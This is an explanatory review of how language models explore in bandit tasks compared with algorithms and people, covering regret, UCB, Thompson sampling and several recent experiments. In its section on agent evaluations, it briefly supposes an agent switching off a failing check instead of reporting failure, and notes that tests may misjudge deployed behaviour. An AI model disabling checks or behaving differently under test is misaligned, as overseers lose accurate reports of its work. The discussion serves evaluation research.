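# Whether language model agents explore like people, and what this means for agent evaluations

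## What exploration is and how it is measured

In the study of decision making, exploration means choosing an option for what it may teach, at some cost in expected immediate reward. Exploitation means choosing the option that looks best on present evidence. Statisticians, psychologists and computer scientists have studied the trade-off between the two for decades, mostly in people, animals and algorithms. In recent years researchers have put large language models through the same experiments. (A large language model is a program that learns from a great mass of text to predict and produce more of it. ChatGPT runs on one.)

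The trade-off now matters in practice because companies use language models as agents, which take many steps on their own towards a goal. Developers often test an agent on short tasks where the useful options are few and easy to find. Customers then give it long, open-ended work in which nobody has listed the options. What the agent does there depends partly on how it searches for them, such as whether it tries a second approach when the first only partly works, or how far it looks beyond the files it started with. If a short test leaves no room for this searching, its results may be a poor guide to what the agent does in use.

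Choosing where to eat in an unfamiliar city involves this trade-off. Suppose a visitor finds a decent restaurant on her first night. Going back would exploit what she knows, while trying the place across the street would be exploring. She expects a slightly worse meal there, but if it turns out better, she can eat there every night that remains. With ten nights left, a chance at nine better dinners is worth risking one bad one. On the last night, she should go wherever she expects to eat best, because she has no later dinners for which to use what she learns.

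### Bandits and regret

Researchers simplify this situation to the multi-armed bandit, a task in which a player repeatedly chooses among options ("arms") and must learn their average rewards by trying them. "One-armed bandit" is an old nickname for a slot machine, and in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) explain the longer name with the story of a gambler who sits down at a machine with several levers and no list of payouts. In *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, Slivkins (2019) dates the field to a 1933 paper by William R. Thompson, who was thinking about clinical trials. The player sees only the reward of the arm she pulls, so she has to explore to learn about the others.

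The usual score is regret, the reward lost by not having chosen the best arm every time. Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, treat it as a more convenient equivalent of total reward. Over $T$ rounds it is

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}\right)$$

where $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best arm and $\mu_{a_t}$ is the average reward of the arm that the player chose in round $t$. Equivalently, take each arm's shortfall against the best arm, multiply it by the number of times the player pulled that arm, and add up the results.

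Suppose there are five arms. One gives a point 60 percent of the time and the other four give a point 40 percent of the time. A player who picks at random for 100 rounds spends about 80 of them on inferior arms and loses an average of 0.2 points each time, for a regret of 16. A player who settles on an inferior arm at the start and stays there has a regret of 20, which is worse than picking at random. Settling on an arm before the evidence warrants it is called premature commitment, and it occurs repeatedly in the experiments on language models.

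If a player never finds the best arm, she keeps losing at the same rate and her regret grows in a straight line, while a good strategy produces a curve that flattens over time. Calculating regret requires $\mu^*$, which only the experimenter knows. In most real work, nobody knows how good the best available option was, so nobody can compute the regret.

### Three rules for choosing an arm

The simplest rule, called greedy, is to always pull the arm with the best estimate so far. Russo and colleagues show how this rule can get stuck on the wrong arm. In their example, three arms pay 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time, and a player starts by expecting 50 percent from each. If her first two pulls are of the worst arm and both pay, her estimate for it rises well above 50 percent. She keeps pulling it, and her estimate settles near the true 70 percent. Her estimates for the other two arms are still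 50 percent, so she never tries them. Three standard rules avoid this problem, and later experiments use them as benchmarks.

Epsilon-greedy follows the greedy rule most of the time but, with a small probability $\varepsilon$ (say, one round in ten), pulls an arm at random. It is crude because, with a fixed $\varepsilon$, it never stops losing reward to random pulls. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) report in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* that if $\varepsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, with the right constant, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

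The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, adds a bonus to each arm's average for being little known, then pulls the arm with the highest total. In the version that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, ran, arm $k$ scores

$$\hat{\mu}_k + \hat{\sigma}_k \sqrt{\frac{2 \log f(t)}{N_k}}, \qquad f(t) = 1 + t\log^2 t$$

where $\hat{\mu}_k$ is the arm's average so far, $\hat{\sigma}_k$ is the spread of its rewards and $N_k$ is the number of pulls it has had. Each pull shrinks the bonus. For a neglected arm the bonus creeps upward as the rounds go by, so the rule comes back to it now and then.

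Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over how good each arm may be, given the results so far. In every round it draws one value at random from each distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw. The chance of pulling an arm therefore equals the probability, given the evidence, that it is the best one. Little-known arms have wide distributions, so they sometimes produce the highest draw, while clearly bad arms almost never do.

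In another example from Russo and colleagues, a player has pulled arms 1 and 2 a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and arm 3 five times, with 2 successes. The greedy rule will probably stay with arm 1 forever. Epsilon-greedy makes as many experimental pulls of arm 2 as of arm 3, although arm 2 is almost certainly worse than arm 1 and arm 3 might be better. Thompson sampling pulls the three arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The UCB formula above gives scores of roughly 0.67, 0.47 and 1.5, so UCB pulls arm 3 next. If that arm keeps succeeding 40 percent of the time, UCB will pull it about seventy more times before returning to arm 1.

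### How people explore

UCB is a model of directed exploration, which means choosing an option because one is uncertain about it. Random exploration is variability in choice that does not depend on which option is uncertain. Epsilon-greedy is the simplest example. Thompson sampling with two arms is also random exploration, because its choices become more variable as total uncertainty about the arms increases, regardless of which arm is uncertain.

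Curiosity and mistakes are hard to tell apart in a person's choices. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* (Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson, 2017) explains why. People learn only about the options they choose, and they mostly choose the ones that have given high rewards. After a few rounds, the option they know least about is usually also the one that looks worst, so the experimenter cannot tell why someone picks it.

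The horizon task, which Robert Wilson and colleagues published in 2014, separates reward from information by controlling what people know before they choose. Participants play many short games with two slot machines. In the first four rounds of each game, they must pull the machine the experimenter indicates. In some games they see three results from one machine and one from the other, and in the rest they see two from each. They then get either one free choice or six, and they know in advance which it will be. The analysis focuses on the first free choice, before reward and information become correlated again.

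In the games with unequal information, the measure of directed exploration is how often people pick the machine they have seen only once. In the games with equal information, people would learn equally from either machine, so picking the one with the lower average counts as random exploration. The number of remaining choices corresponds to the number of remaining nights in the restaurant example. People can't use what they learn from their last choice, so the increase in either behavior when they have six choices left instead of one is a fair measure of exploring on purpose.

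In the original experiment, both measures rose in the long games. Of 30 participants, 25 put a higher value on the lesser-known machine and 28 chose more variably. The machines paid between 1 and 100 points, and in the long games people picked the lesser-known one half the time even when its average was 8 points lower. Zajkowski and colleagues later used magnetic pulses to inhibit a region at the front of the brain during the task. Directed exploration in the long games fell, while random exploration showed no detectable change, which is decent evidence that the two come from partly separate processes.

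Samuel Gershman reached a similar conclusion in 2018 with a different experimental design. *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* (Tomov, Truong and colleagues, 2020) repeated that design with 31 people in a brain scanner. Labels showed whether each of two options was "safe" (the same reward every time) or "risky" (a varying one). When only one option was risky, people favoured it, as UCB predicts. When both were risky, their choices followed the difference in averages less closely than when both were safe, as Thompson sampling predicts. The second effect was weak in this sample (p = 0.07), but earlier runs of the experiment had also found it. A model fitted to the individual choices supported both kinds of exploration. In simulations on the same bandits, a mixture of the two rules earned more than either rule alone.

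However, some individuals seek out uncertain options and others avoid them, so a group can show no preference on average even when most of its members have one. People also perseverate, meaning they tend to repeat their last choice regardless of the reward it gave. Researchers who compare a language model with "human exploration" have to specify which of these habits they mean.

### How a language model takes part

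To test a language model on a bandit task, the experimenter's software writes a prompt that describes the machines and the goal, and the model replies with a choice. The software draws a reward for the chosen machine, adds the choice and reward to a running record, and includes that record in the next prompt. Zhang and colleagues wrote the record as a structured list of rounds, choices and rewards, whereas their human participants clicked coloured buttons on a screen.

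The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed from the first round to the last. In each round, the model works out what it can about the arms afresh from the text in front of it, so deleting the record of earlier rounds erases what it has learned. This ability to pick up a task from the prompt alone is called in-context learning. It differs from training, which changes the weights and is over before the game begins. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) describes two stages of training. Pre-training on large bodies of text produces a general text predictor (a base model), and post-training then turns that predictor into an assistant or agent.

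The experimenter has many small decisions to make about the loop. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) varied several of them. The prompt could list every past round or give only the number of pulls and the average reward for each arm. It could include or omit a hint that exploring is worthwhile. It could ask for a bare answer or for written reasoning first, which many newer models produce by themselves in a so-called thinking mode. Another setting, the temperature, controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words. At temperature zero the output is deterministic, so any remaining exploration must come from how the model uses the record of past rounds.

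### Agents, budgets and evaluations

An agent here is a language model that acts in several steps, sees the results and chooses what to do next. A model in the bandit loop is already a very small agent. A working agent might search the web, edit files and run programs. Its scaffold is the software around the model that gives it those tools, a memory and a loop in which to act. The interaction budget is the number of actions, queries or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) that the agent may use on a task.

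The action budget serves as the horizon. An agent with ten actions left has less reason to experiment than one with a thousand. If agents respond to the horizon as people do, an agent that would explore a great deal in longer work will explore little in a short test.

The two broad kinds of agent test are capability evaluations, which measure what an agent can do when it tries, and propensity evaluations, which measure what it tends to do when it is free to choose. A capability evaluation might test whether the agent can find the fault in a program or break into a practice server. A propensity evaluation might give it a fault it cannot fix by the permitted means, and record whether it reports the failure or switches off the check that keeps failing. Both kinds are supposed to inform people about deployed behaviour, which is what the agent does in real use. Exploration could distort either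 kind. An agent that commits early to one bad approach may fail a task that it has the skill to solve, which makes its capability score too low. In a propensity evaluation, the tempting option may lie twenty steps away from the obvious path, and an agent that never explores that far will look well behaved for a reason that has little to do with its inclinations.

### Three separate questions

Discussions of this subject tend to conflate three questions that have to be answered separately: whether the agent explores as people do, whether it explores well, and whether it explores the same way in a test as it does in use.

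A model can score as well as people while exploring differently. Zhang and colleagues tested three models that newer ones have since overtaken (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) on a ten-round, two-armed task that 45 people had also played. When the models answered without reasoning first, their regret was close to that of people, but they showed less directed exploration and more random variation. These differences had little effect on regret because the task was easy. The best and worst players' regret differed by roughly one wrong choice.

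Exploring like a person also does not guarantee exploring well. An ideal player of the horizon task would show no random variation, but the participants showed a lot. They also valued information more than the ideal player would, and a model that copied them perfectly would copy both faults. People did much better in the task Zhang and colleagues used, a four-armed bandit whose payoffs drift over 300 rounds. They had lower regret than every language model in the comparison, and lower regret than UCB, Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy, whose guarantees assume fixed payoffs. How well a strategy explores therefore depends on the environment, and a rule that is close to ideal in one bandit can be a poor benchmark in another.

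An early experiment by Krishnamurthy and colleagues shows how a prompt can change a model's exploration, and so why its behavior in tests may not match its behavior in use. They gave GPT-4 the five-armed bandit described above, with one arm that gave a reward 60 percent of the time and four that did so 40 percent of the time. With a plain prompt and a raw list of past rounds, GPT-4 permanently stopped choosing the best arm early on in more than 60 percent of the runs. With a prompt that hinted at exploring, supplied the average for each arm and asked for written reasoning, such failures were very rare, and the rewards matched those of Thompson sampling. Neither prompt came from a real deployment, so the experiment does not demonstrate a gap between test and use. But a tester who used one prompt and a customer who used the other would have formed opposite views of the same model. The successful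 prompt also relied on averages for each option, which are rarely available in open-ended work because an agent on a long project may try most things only once.

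## Bandit experiments that compare language models with algorithms

The runs in which GPT-4 stopped choosing the best of five arms were part of a much larger study. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested whether any ordinary prompt would make a language model explore as well as a standard bandit algorithm. They used three models from 2023: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. All three are long out of date, but several later experiments reused the task, the prompts or the scoring method.

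Most runs lasted 100 rounds. The hard version was the five-armed bandit with payoffs of 60 and 40 percent. The easy version had four arms, with 75 percent for the best one and 25 percent for the rest. The experimenters built their prompts from five two-way choices, which makes 32 designs: the hint about exploring, the form of the history, the request for written reasoning, whether the arms appeared as buttons to press or advertisements to show to users, and whether the model had to name one arm or give a probability for every arm. They set the temperature to 0 or 1. They tested GPT-3.5 on 48 combinations of these settings. Because GPT-4 cost much more, they tested it on only ten in the main experiment, with ten runs of each.

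On the hard task, the only combination that worked was GPT-4 at temperature zero with buttons, the hint, the averages and written reasoning. Even this combination did worse after small changes to the prompt. GPT-4 often skipped the reasoning when the request for it appeared only in the opening instructions, so the successful prompt repeated the request at the end. Without the repetition, GPT-4 permanently stopped choosing the best arm in three of ten runs. In a longer test of 200 rounds, such failures rose from about one run in 40 to about five in 40 when a raw list replaced the averages. These samples are small, and either difference could be due to chance.

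### Two ways to fail

The commonest failure was what the researchers called a suffix failure, in which the player never picks the best arm again after some early round. They measured it as the share of $N$ runs in which the best arm is missing from round $t$ to the final round $T$:

$$\text{SuffFailFreq}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{run } r \text{ has no pull of the best arm in rounds } t,\dots,T\right]$$

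They usually set $t$ to the halfway point. A longer game is unlikely to help such a run, because the agent can only learn how good the best arm is by pulling it.

In a uniform-like failure, the model keeps choosing all the arms about equally often and never narrows them down. The researchers detected this by multiplying the least-chosen arm's share of rounds by the number of arms. A score of 1 means a perfectly even spread, and a score near 0 means the player has nearly stopped choosing at least one arm. A good algorithm's score falls as it gathers evidence, but GPT-4's stayed high when the prompt asked it for probabilities and the software used them to draw an arm.

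These are some of the results for the hard task after 100 rounds. Rewards are scaled so that 0 is the expected result of pulling only inferior arms and 1 is the expected result of pulling only the best arm. Each algorithm had 1,000 runs, and GPT-4 had ten per prompt.

| Player | Median reward | Runs with a suffix failure | Evenness of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.47 | 1% | 0.28 |
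| UCB | 0.55 | 2% | 0.18 |
| Greedy rule | 0.40 | 48% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 0.63 | 50% | 0.03 |
| GPT-4, plain prompt, temperature 1 | 0.70 | 40% | 0.04 |
| GPT-4, plain prompt, asked for probabilities | 0.33 | 0% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4, successful prompt | 0.47 | 0% | 0.33 |

Judged by reward alone, the plain prompt looks better than the successful prompt and both of the good algorithms. This is because its runs fall into two groups. In some, GPT-4 finds the best arm early and keeps choosing it, earning nearly the maximum reward, while in the others it almost never chooses that arm. With only ten runs, one more lucky run can move the median a long way. Exploring also lowers reward at the start, and 100 rounds leaves little time to make up the loss.

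Over 100 rounds, the difference in reward between a player who explores and one who doesn't can be hard to detect. Suppose one player chooses an arm immediately, never switches, and has an even chance of having picked the best. It averages 60 points in half of its runs and 40 in the other half, or 50 overall. A more careful player spends 50 rounds trying all five arms equally, correctly identifies the best one and stays with it. It earns 22 points and then 30, for a total of 52. Over ten runs, luck typically shifts the first player's average by three or four points, which is more than the careful player's two-point advantage. Over 500 rounds, the same players average 250 and 292 points, and luck typically shifts the first player's ten-run average by about 16, so the advantage is much easier to see. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran the plain prompt for 500 rounds, its reward did fall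 clearly behind. But every round is a separate query to the model, and their GPT-4 robustness checks and main runs already took about 50,000 queries. Counting suffix failures let them detect the problem without running much longer games.

Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) later used the same measure in *DORA Explorer* to test Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model, over 500 rounds. At temperatures of 0 and 0.7, the model had suffix failures in 90 percent of its 20 runs, compared with 47 percent for the greedy rule and 1 percent for UCB. It chose the best arm in 10 percent of all rounds, as it would if it had stuck with its first arm in every run and that arm had been the best in two of them. A temperature of 1.5 eliminated the suffix failures and cut the regret from 90 to 35. That was still about twice UCB's 18, because the added randomness kept the model from settling on the best arm once it had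 found it.

### Exploiting and proposing

GPT-4 with the plain prompt did not simply follow the greedy rule, since it picked the arm with the highest average so far in only 52 percent of rounds. It may have been misreading the record. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025), Harris and Slivkins, two members of the same research group, tested exploiting separately from exploring. They gave models a finished record of results for five arms and asked for a single choice, where the right answer was the arm with the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often got it wrong, and did worse when the record was longer or the top two averages were closer. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes. The older models' apparent failure to explore was therefore probably due in part to bad arithmetic over a long list, and newer models have overcome this problem on simple bandits.

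The same models did worse on contextual bandits, where the best arm depends on circumstances that change from round to round. In one puzzle, two numbers on a screen affected what each of two buttons paid, and the model had to choose a button for a new pair of numbers. Knowing each button's average payoff is little help, because the model has to work out from past rounds how the numbers relate to the payoffs. Harris and Slivkins found that linear regression, a standard statistical method that fits a straight-line relationship to the data, did better than the models.

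That comparison slightly favored the regression because the payoffs were linear. The second puzzle, which had nonlinear payoffs, is better evidence. It described objects in a room and offered actions such as eating the food or leaving. The regression now had the wrong form for the problem and chose correctly only about 70 percent of the time, but every model, including GPT-5.2, still did worse.

The GPT-5 models could not be given tools at the time, which matters because a current agent could write and run the regression itself. With a Python interpreter, GPT-4 did better than GPT-5.2 on the numerical puzzle, but the experiment cost about $70 and took more than six hours, instead of a few dollars and five minutes. GPT-4o with an interpreter did worst of all on the puzzle with the room, so having the tool did not guarantee that a model would choose a suitable method.

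In the exploration half of their paper (final version August 2026), Harris and Slivkins asked models to propose a short list of options from a very large set. The UCB algorithm then chose among the proposals for 1,000 rounds. One task was to recommend films to each of 943 users from a catalogue of 1,682. With ten films per list, proposals from two small open models earned 672 and 735 points, while randomly chosen films earned 570. With 19 films per list, the two models earned 675 and 678, while a list of one random film from each genre earned 617.

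In two other tasks, models proposed titles for a scientific paper after reading its abstract, or answers to open-ended questions such as what makes a life fulfilling. The reward was the measured similarity in meaning to a hidden target, which was the real title in the first task and a deliberately contrarian answer in the second. The models easily beat the baselines in both tasks, but the baselines were weak. One used the titles of other papers, so it could not include the right one. Another picked random points in a space of meanings, most of which are unlikely to be close to any sensible answer.

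The film result is more convincing, and it shows that a model can use general knowledge to find good options in a space too large to search. This is a different skill from exploring in the sense of giving up some expected reward to learn something, because the model listed the options in advance and UCB chose which ones to try. In the title task, a single proposal already earned most of the reward. Going from one title to five raised the average reward only from 0.63 to 0.68 for papers on general relativity, and made no difference for one branch of particle physics.

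### When the arms have names

A good first guess can also discourage a model from checking. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) changed the names of a bandit's arms but not their payoffs. There were three arms, worth 75, 50 and 25 points, and ten rounds. In the main version, each arm gave the same number of points on every pull, so one pull showed exactly what it was worth. A player who ignores the names should try each arm once and then stay with the best. This results in 75 points of regret out of a possible 500, or 0.15 on the paper's scale from 0 to 1, which is what UCB scored.

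When the arms had random strings as names, the open model Qwen3-32B had a regret of 0.16. When the names were "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest" and matched the payoffs, it chose the best arm from the start and its regret was 0.00. When the experimenters swapped the top and bottom names, its regret rose to 0.79. Another open model, OLMo-3.1 32B, followed the names even more closely. In a version of the task about recommending clothes, it chose the arm called "Highest" in every round of every run, whether that arm paid 75 points or 25.

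Starting with an arm called "Highest" is reasonable, and when it gives 25 points, the player has no evidence yet that another arm would give more. But never trying another arm is a mistake, because the player would lose at most 50 points by pulling one once.

Less explicit names had weaker and more variable effects. In a farming version, swapping field names like "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert" raised Qwen's regret from 0.10 to 0.28 and OLMo's from 0.01 to 0.97. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite usually tried all three arms whatever their names. Its main lapse was in the clothing version, where the arms were named after garments that did or did not suit the weather. Its regret there rose from 0.07 with apt names to 0.56 with misleading ones. It is hard to say whether Gemini explores better than the other two models, because the experimenters limited them to 150 tokens of reasoning but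 set no limit for Gemini.

Austin and colleagues also tried subtracting 100 points from every payoff, so that the arms paid −25, −50 and −75. This didn't change the differences between the arms or the best strategy, but the models explored considerably more. With misleading rank names in the clothing task, OLMo's regret fell from 1.00 to 0.38. In a follow-up, the experimenters forced the first choice and set its payoff between −2 and 2. Qwen and OLMo became much more likely to switch arms once the payoff dropped below zero. They seemed to treat any positive number as good enough, although zero had no special meaning in the task. If agents react to results in the same way, they will be most likely to stop looking when their first approach has partly worked, but the experiment did not test this.

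Adding a warning to the prompt that names may be misleading helped only a little. In the clothing task with misleading rank names, the warning reduced Qwen's regret from 448 points to 390. Adding "Make sure to explore" as well reduced regret to 95. When the names were accurate, the same two additions raised Qwen's regret from 5 points to 83, so whether to include them depends on how much the user trusts the names.

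Each of these conditions had only ten runs, or 20 in the follow-up, and the authors say that firm statistical claims would need more. A change from 0.00 to 1.00 is too large to be due to chance, even with ten runs, but many of the smaller differences could easily be, such as Qwen's 0.09 with apt positive adjectives as names against 0.16 with random strings.

### Choosing between two peers

In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the arms with other agents. In each round, a model had to give a simple arithmetic question to one of two peers, without knowing that one answered correctly 60 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each played 30 runs of 50 rounds. The prompt listed each peer's number of attempts and success rate, and included an instruction to reason carefully and a note that a peer with few attempts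 might be underexplored. A similar prompt had worked for GPT-4 on the five-armed bandit.

In this experiment, the language models settled on one peer within the first few rounds, and in a good number of runs it was the worse one. Their runs clustered at two extremes, with the better peer getting either almost all of the 50 questions or almost none. UCB sent most questions to the better peer in most runs and still tried the other occasionally. GPT-5 spread its choices somewhat more than the other two models, but its runs often ended at the same extremes. Qwen often gave nearly every question to a peer that was right 10 percent of the time when the other was right 50 percent of the time.

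60 and 50 percent are hard to tell apart in 50 rounds. Even if a player gave each peer 25 questions, the worse one would finish ahead about one time in five. A sensible player can therefore end up preferring the wrong peer, but would not stop checking after a handful of questions, when the evidence is even weaker.

The greedy rule is a simple example of how this lock-in can happen. Suppose a chooser tries the better peer, A, and the worse peer, B, once each, then always picks the one with the higher success rate so far.

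1. A gets its first question wrong, which happens 40 percent of the time. Its success rate is 0 out of 1.
2. B gets its first question right, which happens 50 percent of the time. Its success rate is 1 out of 1.
3. The chooser now prefers B. If B gets the next ten questions wrong, its success rate drops to 1 out of 11, or 9 percent, which is still higher than A's 0 percent.

B's success rate can never reach zero, because its first correct answer stays on the record. A's can never rise, because A gets no more questions. Two unlucky results have therefore settled the matter permanently, and the chance of both happening is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percent. In general, if the peers are right with probabilities $\mu_A > \mu_B$, this one sequence of events contributes an expected regret over $T$ rounds of

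$$(1-\mu_A)\,\mu_B\,(\mu_A-\mu_B)\,(T-1)$$

which grows in a straight line with $T$. Choi and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of peers, using success rates of 75 and 25 percent.

UCB returns to A because its bonus for A keeps growing while A gets no questions. In Choi and colleagues' version, a peer's score in round $t$ is its success rate plus $\sqrt{\log t / n}$, where $n$ is the number of questions it has had. Suppose that B alternates between wrong and right answers after its lucky start. By round six, B has 2 correct answers out of 4 and a score of 0.5 + 0.67 = 1.17. A scores 0 + 1.34 = 1.34, so it gets its second question.

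Language models can also get stuck on one arm without any misleading results. In a much larger experiment, with 200 runs of 100 rounds in every condition, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek on two arms that each gave a reward 25 percent of the time. The models nearly always began with the arm that the prompt named first. At temperature zero, they made at least 80 percent of their choices from a single arm in 90 to 97 percent of runs, and they switched arms after only 3 to 9 percent of unrewarded rounds. This did not lower their expected score, since the arms were equally good. When one arm gave a reward 75 percent of the time and the other 25, the models scored up to 74 points, compared with an expected 75 for the best strategy. However, the better arm was always the one they tended to start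 with, so the high score is weak evidence that they learned anything. The models had to answer in a single token with no written reasoning, and models in a thinking mode might behave differently.

Language models do not always act on correct reasoning. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes this "knowing-doing gap" in Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google. The model worked through the UCB rule correctly 87 percent of the time, but it chose the arm that the rule recommended in only 21 percent of those cases. In 58 percent of them, it chose the best-scoring arm among those it had already tried.

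Choi and colleagues found a different weakness in Qwen2.5-7B, which could follow UCB scores but not reliably calculate them, whereas Gemma often calculated the scores but then did not follow them. They tested Qwen with one peer that was right 60 percent of the time and another that was right 40 percent of the time. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen relied mostly on the worse peer in the last ten rounds of half its runs. Adding the UCB formula to the prompt reduced this to 23 percent of runs, and providing scores from a calculator reduced it to zero. A fix that works for one model may therefore do little for another, which is one reason some researchers train models on bandit tasks instead of rewording the prompt.

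### What bandits can and cannot measure

All of these results depend on the experimenter having set the payoffs. Because the payoffs were known, Krishnamurthy and colleagues could report that GPT-4 abandoned the best arm in half of its runs, while UCB did so in 2 percent of its runs. Austin and colleagues could likewise change three names, keep everything else the same, and measure the resulting loss in points. For most real work, nobody can calculate regret or how often an agent abandons the best option.

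To allow this precision, the tasks have only two to five options, which the player can see in a list and try as often as it likes. UCB begins by trying every arm once, so with the full catalogue of 1,682 films it would have run out of rounds before trying them all. An agent doing open-ended work can't try most of its options either, so it has to judge from what they mean which few are worth trying. Tasks with unlabeled buttons don't test this judgment, although Harris and Slivkins found language models most useful for it. When the options have meaningful names, the same model can be almost perfect or almost as bad as possible, depending on whether the names are accurate or misleading. A failure rate measured on unlabeled buttons is therefore a poor estimate of how often an agent will abandon a good approach in real work, but it does show that a model can permanently drop the best option even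 with the full record of its choices in the prompt.

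## Bandit experiments that compare language models with people

Comparing a language model with an algorithm such as UCB shows how well the model explores in a given bandit, but testing whether it explores like people requires data from people playing the same game. Binz and Schulz (2022) made an early comparison with people in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, in which GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, played a text version of the horizon task. The task later became part of *CogBench* (2024), a battery of psychology tests.

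GPT-3 had a lower average regret than people (2.72 against 3.24). Its advantage came from the start of the long games. By the last choice, people were slightly ahead, though that difference could be due to chance. GPT-3 was no more likely to pick the lesser-known machine when it had six choices left than when it had one, so it showed no directed exploration. It tended to pick whichever machine it had seen more often. Binz and Schulz suspect that this came from training the model to predict the next word, because a phrase that has just appeared several times is likely to appear again. Six choices leave little time to use what exploration reveals, so GPT-3 lost very little by not exploring.

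### Two tasks with human records

Zhang and colleagues used longer sequences of choices and newer models. Their short task had ten rounds with two slot machines, and for it they used records of 45 people who had each played 20 games online. In every game, the computer drew each machine's average from a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 10. Single rewards varied around that average with a variance of 10 (a standard deviation of about 3.2), so a player could learn a lot about a machine from one pull.

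For the long task, with four arms and 300 rounds, the human records came from 31 men, mostly university students, who had taken a placebo in a drug study. The arms started with averages of 20, 40, 60 and 80, which then drifted:

$$\mu_{k,t+1} = \lambda\mu_{k,t} + (1-\lambda)\theta + \omega_t, \qquad \lambda = 0.9836,\quad \theta = 50$$

Here $\omega_t$ is a random step. Each average drifts randomly but tends to return toward 50, so an arm that was poor at the start may be the best one a hundred rounds later. A player who never tries that arm again will miss the change.

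GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 played both tasks in two settings, one where they answered immediately and one where they were first invited to "think out loud". Three other models had built-in reasoning. The experimenters could set OpenAI's o3-mini to low or high effort and could turn off Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking, but DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned first. Each model played 300 short games and 15 long ones in each setting. Newer models have since overtaken the three reasoning models too.

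The conditions for people and models differed in more than the use of buttons or text. People had to remember earlier rewards, while every prompt included a full list of them. People also played 20 short games in a row, so they could learn how much the machines usually differ, whereas the model started each game with no results from earlier games in its prompt. The prompts also began by describing the model as "a real human agent", which may have encouraged it to imitate one.

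### A model of choice

Zhang and colleagues fitted a standard psychological model to whole sequences of choices to separate directed from random exploration. The model has one part for what the player believes and another for how the player chooses.

The player is assumed to hold an estimate $Q_k$ of each arm's average and a standard deviation $S_k$ for how uncertain that estimate is. After a reward $r$ from the chosen arm, a rule known as the Kalman filter updates both:

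$$\kappa = \frac{S_k^2}{S_k^2 + \sigma_0^2}, \qquad Q_k \leftarrow Q_k + \kappa\,(r - Q_k), \qquad S_k^2 \leftarrow (1-\kappa)\,S_k^2$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance of single rewards. The gain $\kappa$ is close to 1 when the player knows little compared with the noise in the rewards, and the estimate then moves almost all the way to the new result. Estimates for the other arms stay the same. In the drifting task, there is a further step between rounds for every arm:

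$$Q_k \leftarrow \lambda Q_k + (1-\lambda)\,\theta, \qquad S_k^2 \leftarrow \lambda^2 S_k^2 + \sigma_d^2$$

with $\sigma_d^2 = 2.8$ for the random drift. This makes the player less certain about an arm the longer it goes untried.

The second part turns beliefs into choice probabilities with a softmax function, which gives higher-scoring arms a higher chance:

$$P(a_t = k) = \frac{\exp\{\beta\,[\,Q_k + \varphi S_k + \rho\,\mathbf{1}(a_{t-1}=k)\,]\}}{\sum_i \exp\{\beta\,[\,Q_i + \varphi S_i + \rho\,\mathbf{1}(a_{t-1}=i)\,]\}}$$

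The uncertainty bonus $\varphi$ measures directed exploration and is positive if the player favors uncertain arms, negative if the player avoids them. The perseveration bonus $\rho$ is the number of points by which the player favors the arm chosen in the last round. $\beta$ measures how closely choices follow the scores, and a low $\beta$ counts as random exploration.

In a short example game, both machines start with $Q = 0$ and $S^2 = 100$, the noise variance is 10, and the first pull yields 10 points.

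1. The gain is $\kappa = 100/110 = 0.909$.
2. The tried machine's estimate rises to $0.909 \times 10 = 9.09$.
3. Its variance falls to $0.091 \times 100 = 9.09$, which is a standard deviation of about 3.0.
4. The untried machine still has an estimate of 0 and a standard deviation of 10.

If we ignore perseveration, the untried machine scores higher only when $10\varphi > 9.09 + 3.0\varphi$, which means $\varphi$ must be greater than about 1.3. A player with a smaller $\varphi$ will usually stay, but may still switch by chance if $\beta$ is low.

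### Ten rounds with two machines

The table gives the average fitted values of $\varphi$ and $\beta$ for the short task, along with total regret per game. The fourth column shows the chance of trying the second machine after the first has given 10 points, as in the example above. This chance comes from the softmax formula with each player's fitted $\varphi$, $\beta$ and $\rho$.

| Player | $\varphi$ | $\beta$ | Chance of trying the other machine | Regret |
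|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.08 | 0.44 | 24% | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.26 | 0.21 | 9% | 13.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, thinking aloud | 0.11 | 0.29 | 8% | 12.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.11 | 0.26 | 5% | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, thinking aloud | 1.67 | 0.30 | 55% | 15.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.22 | 0.27 | 5% | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, thinking aloud | 2.55 | 0.32 | 89% | 16.6 |
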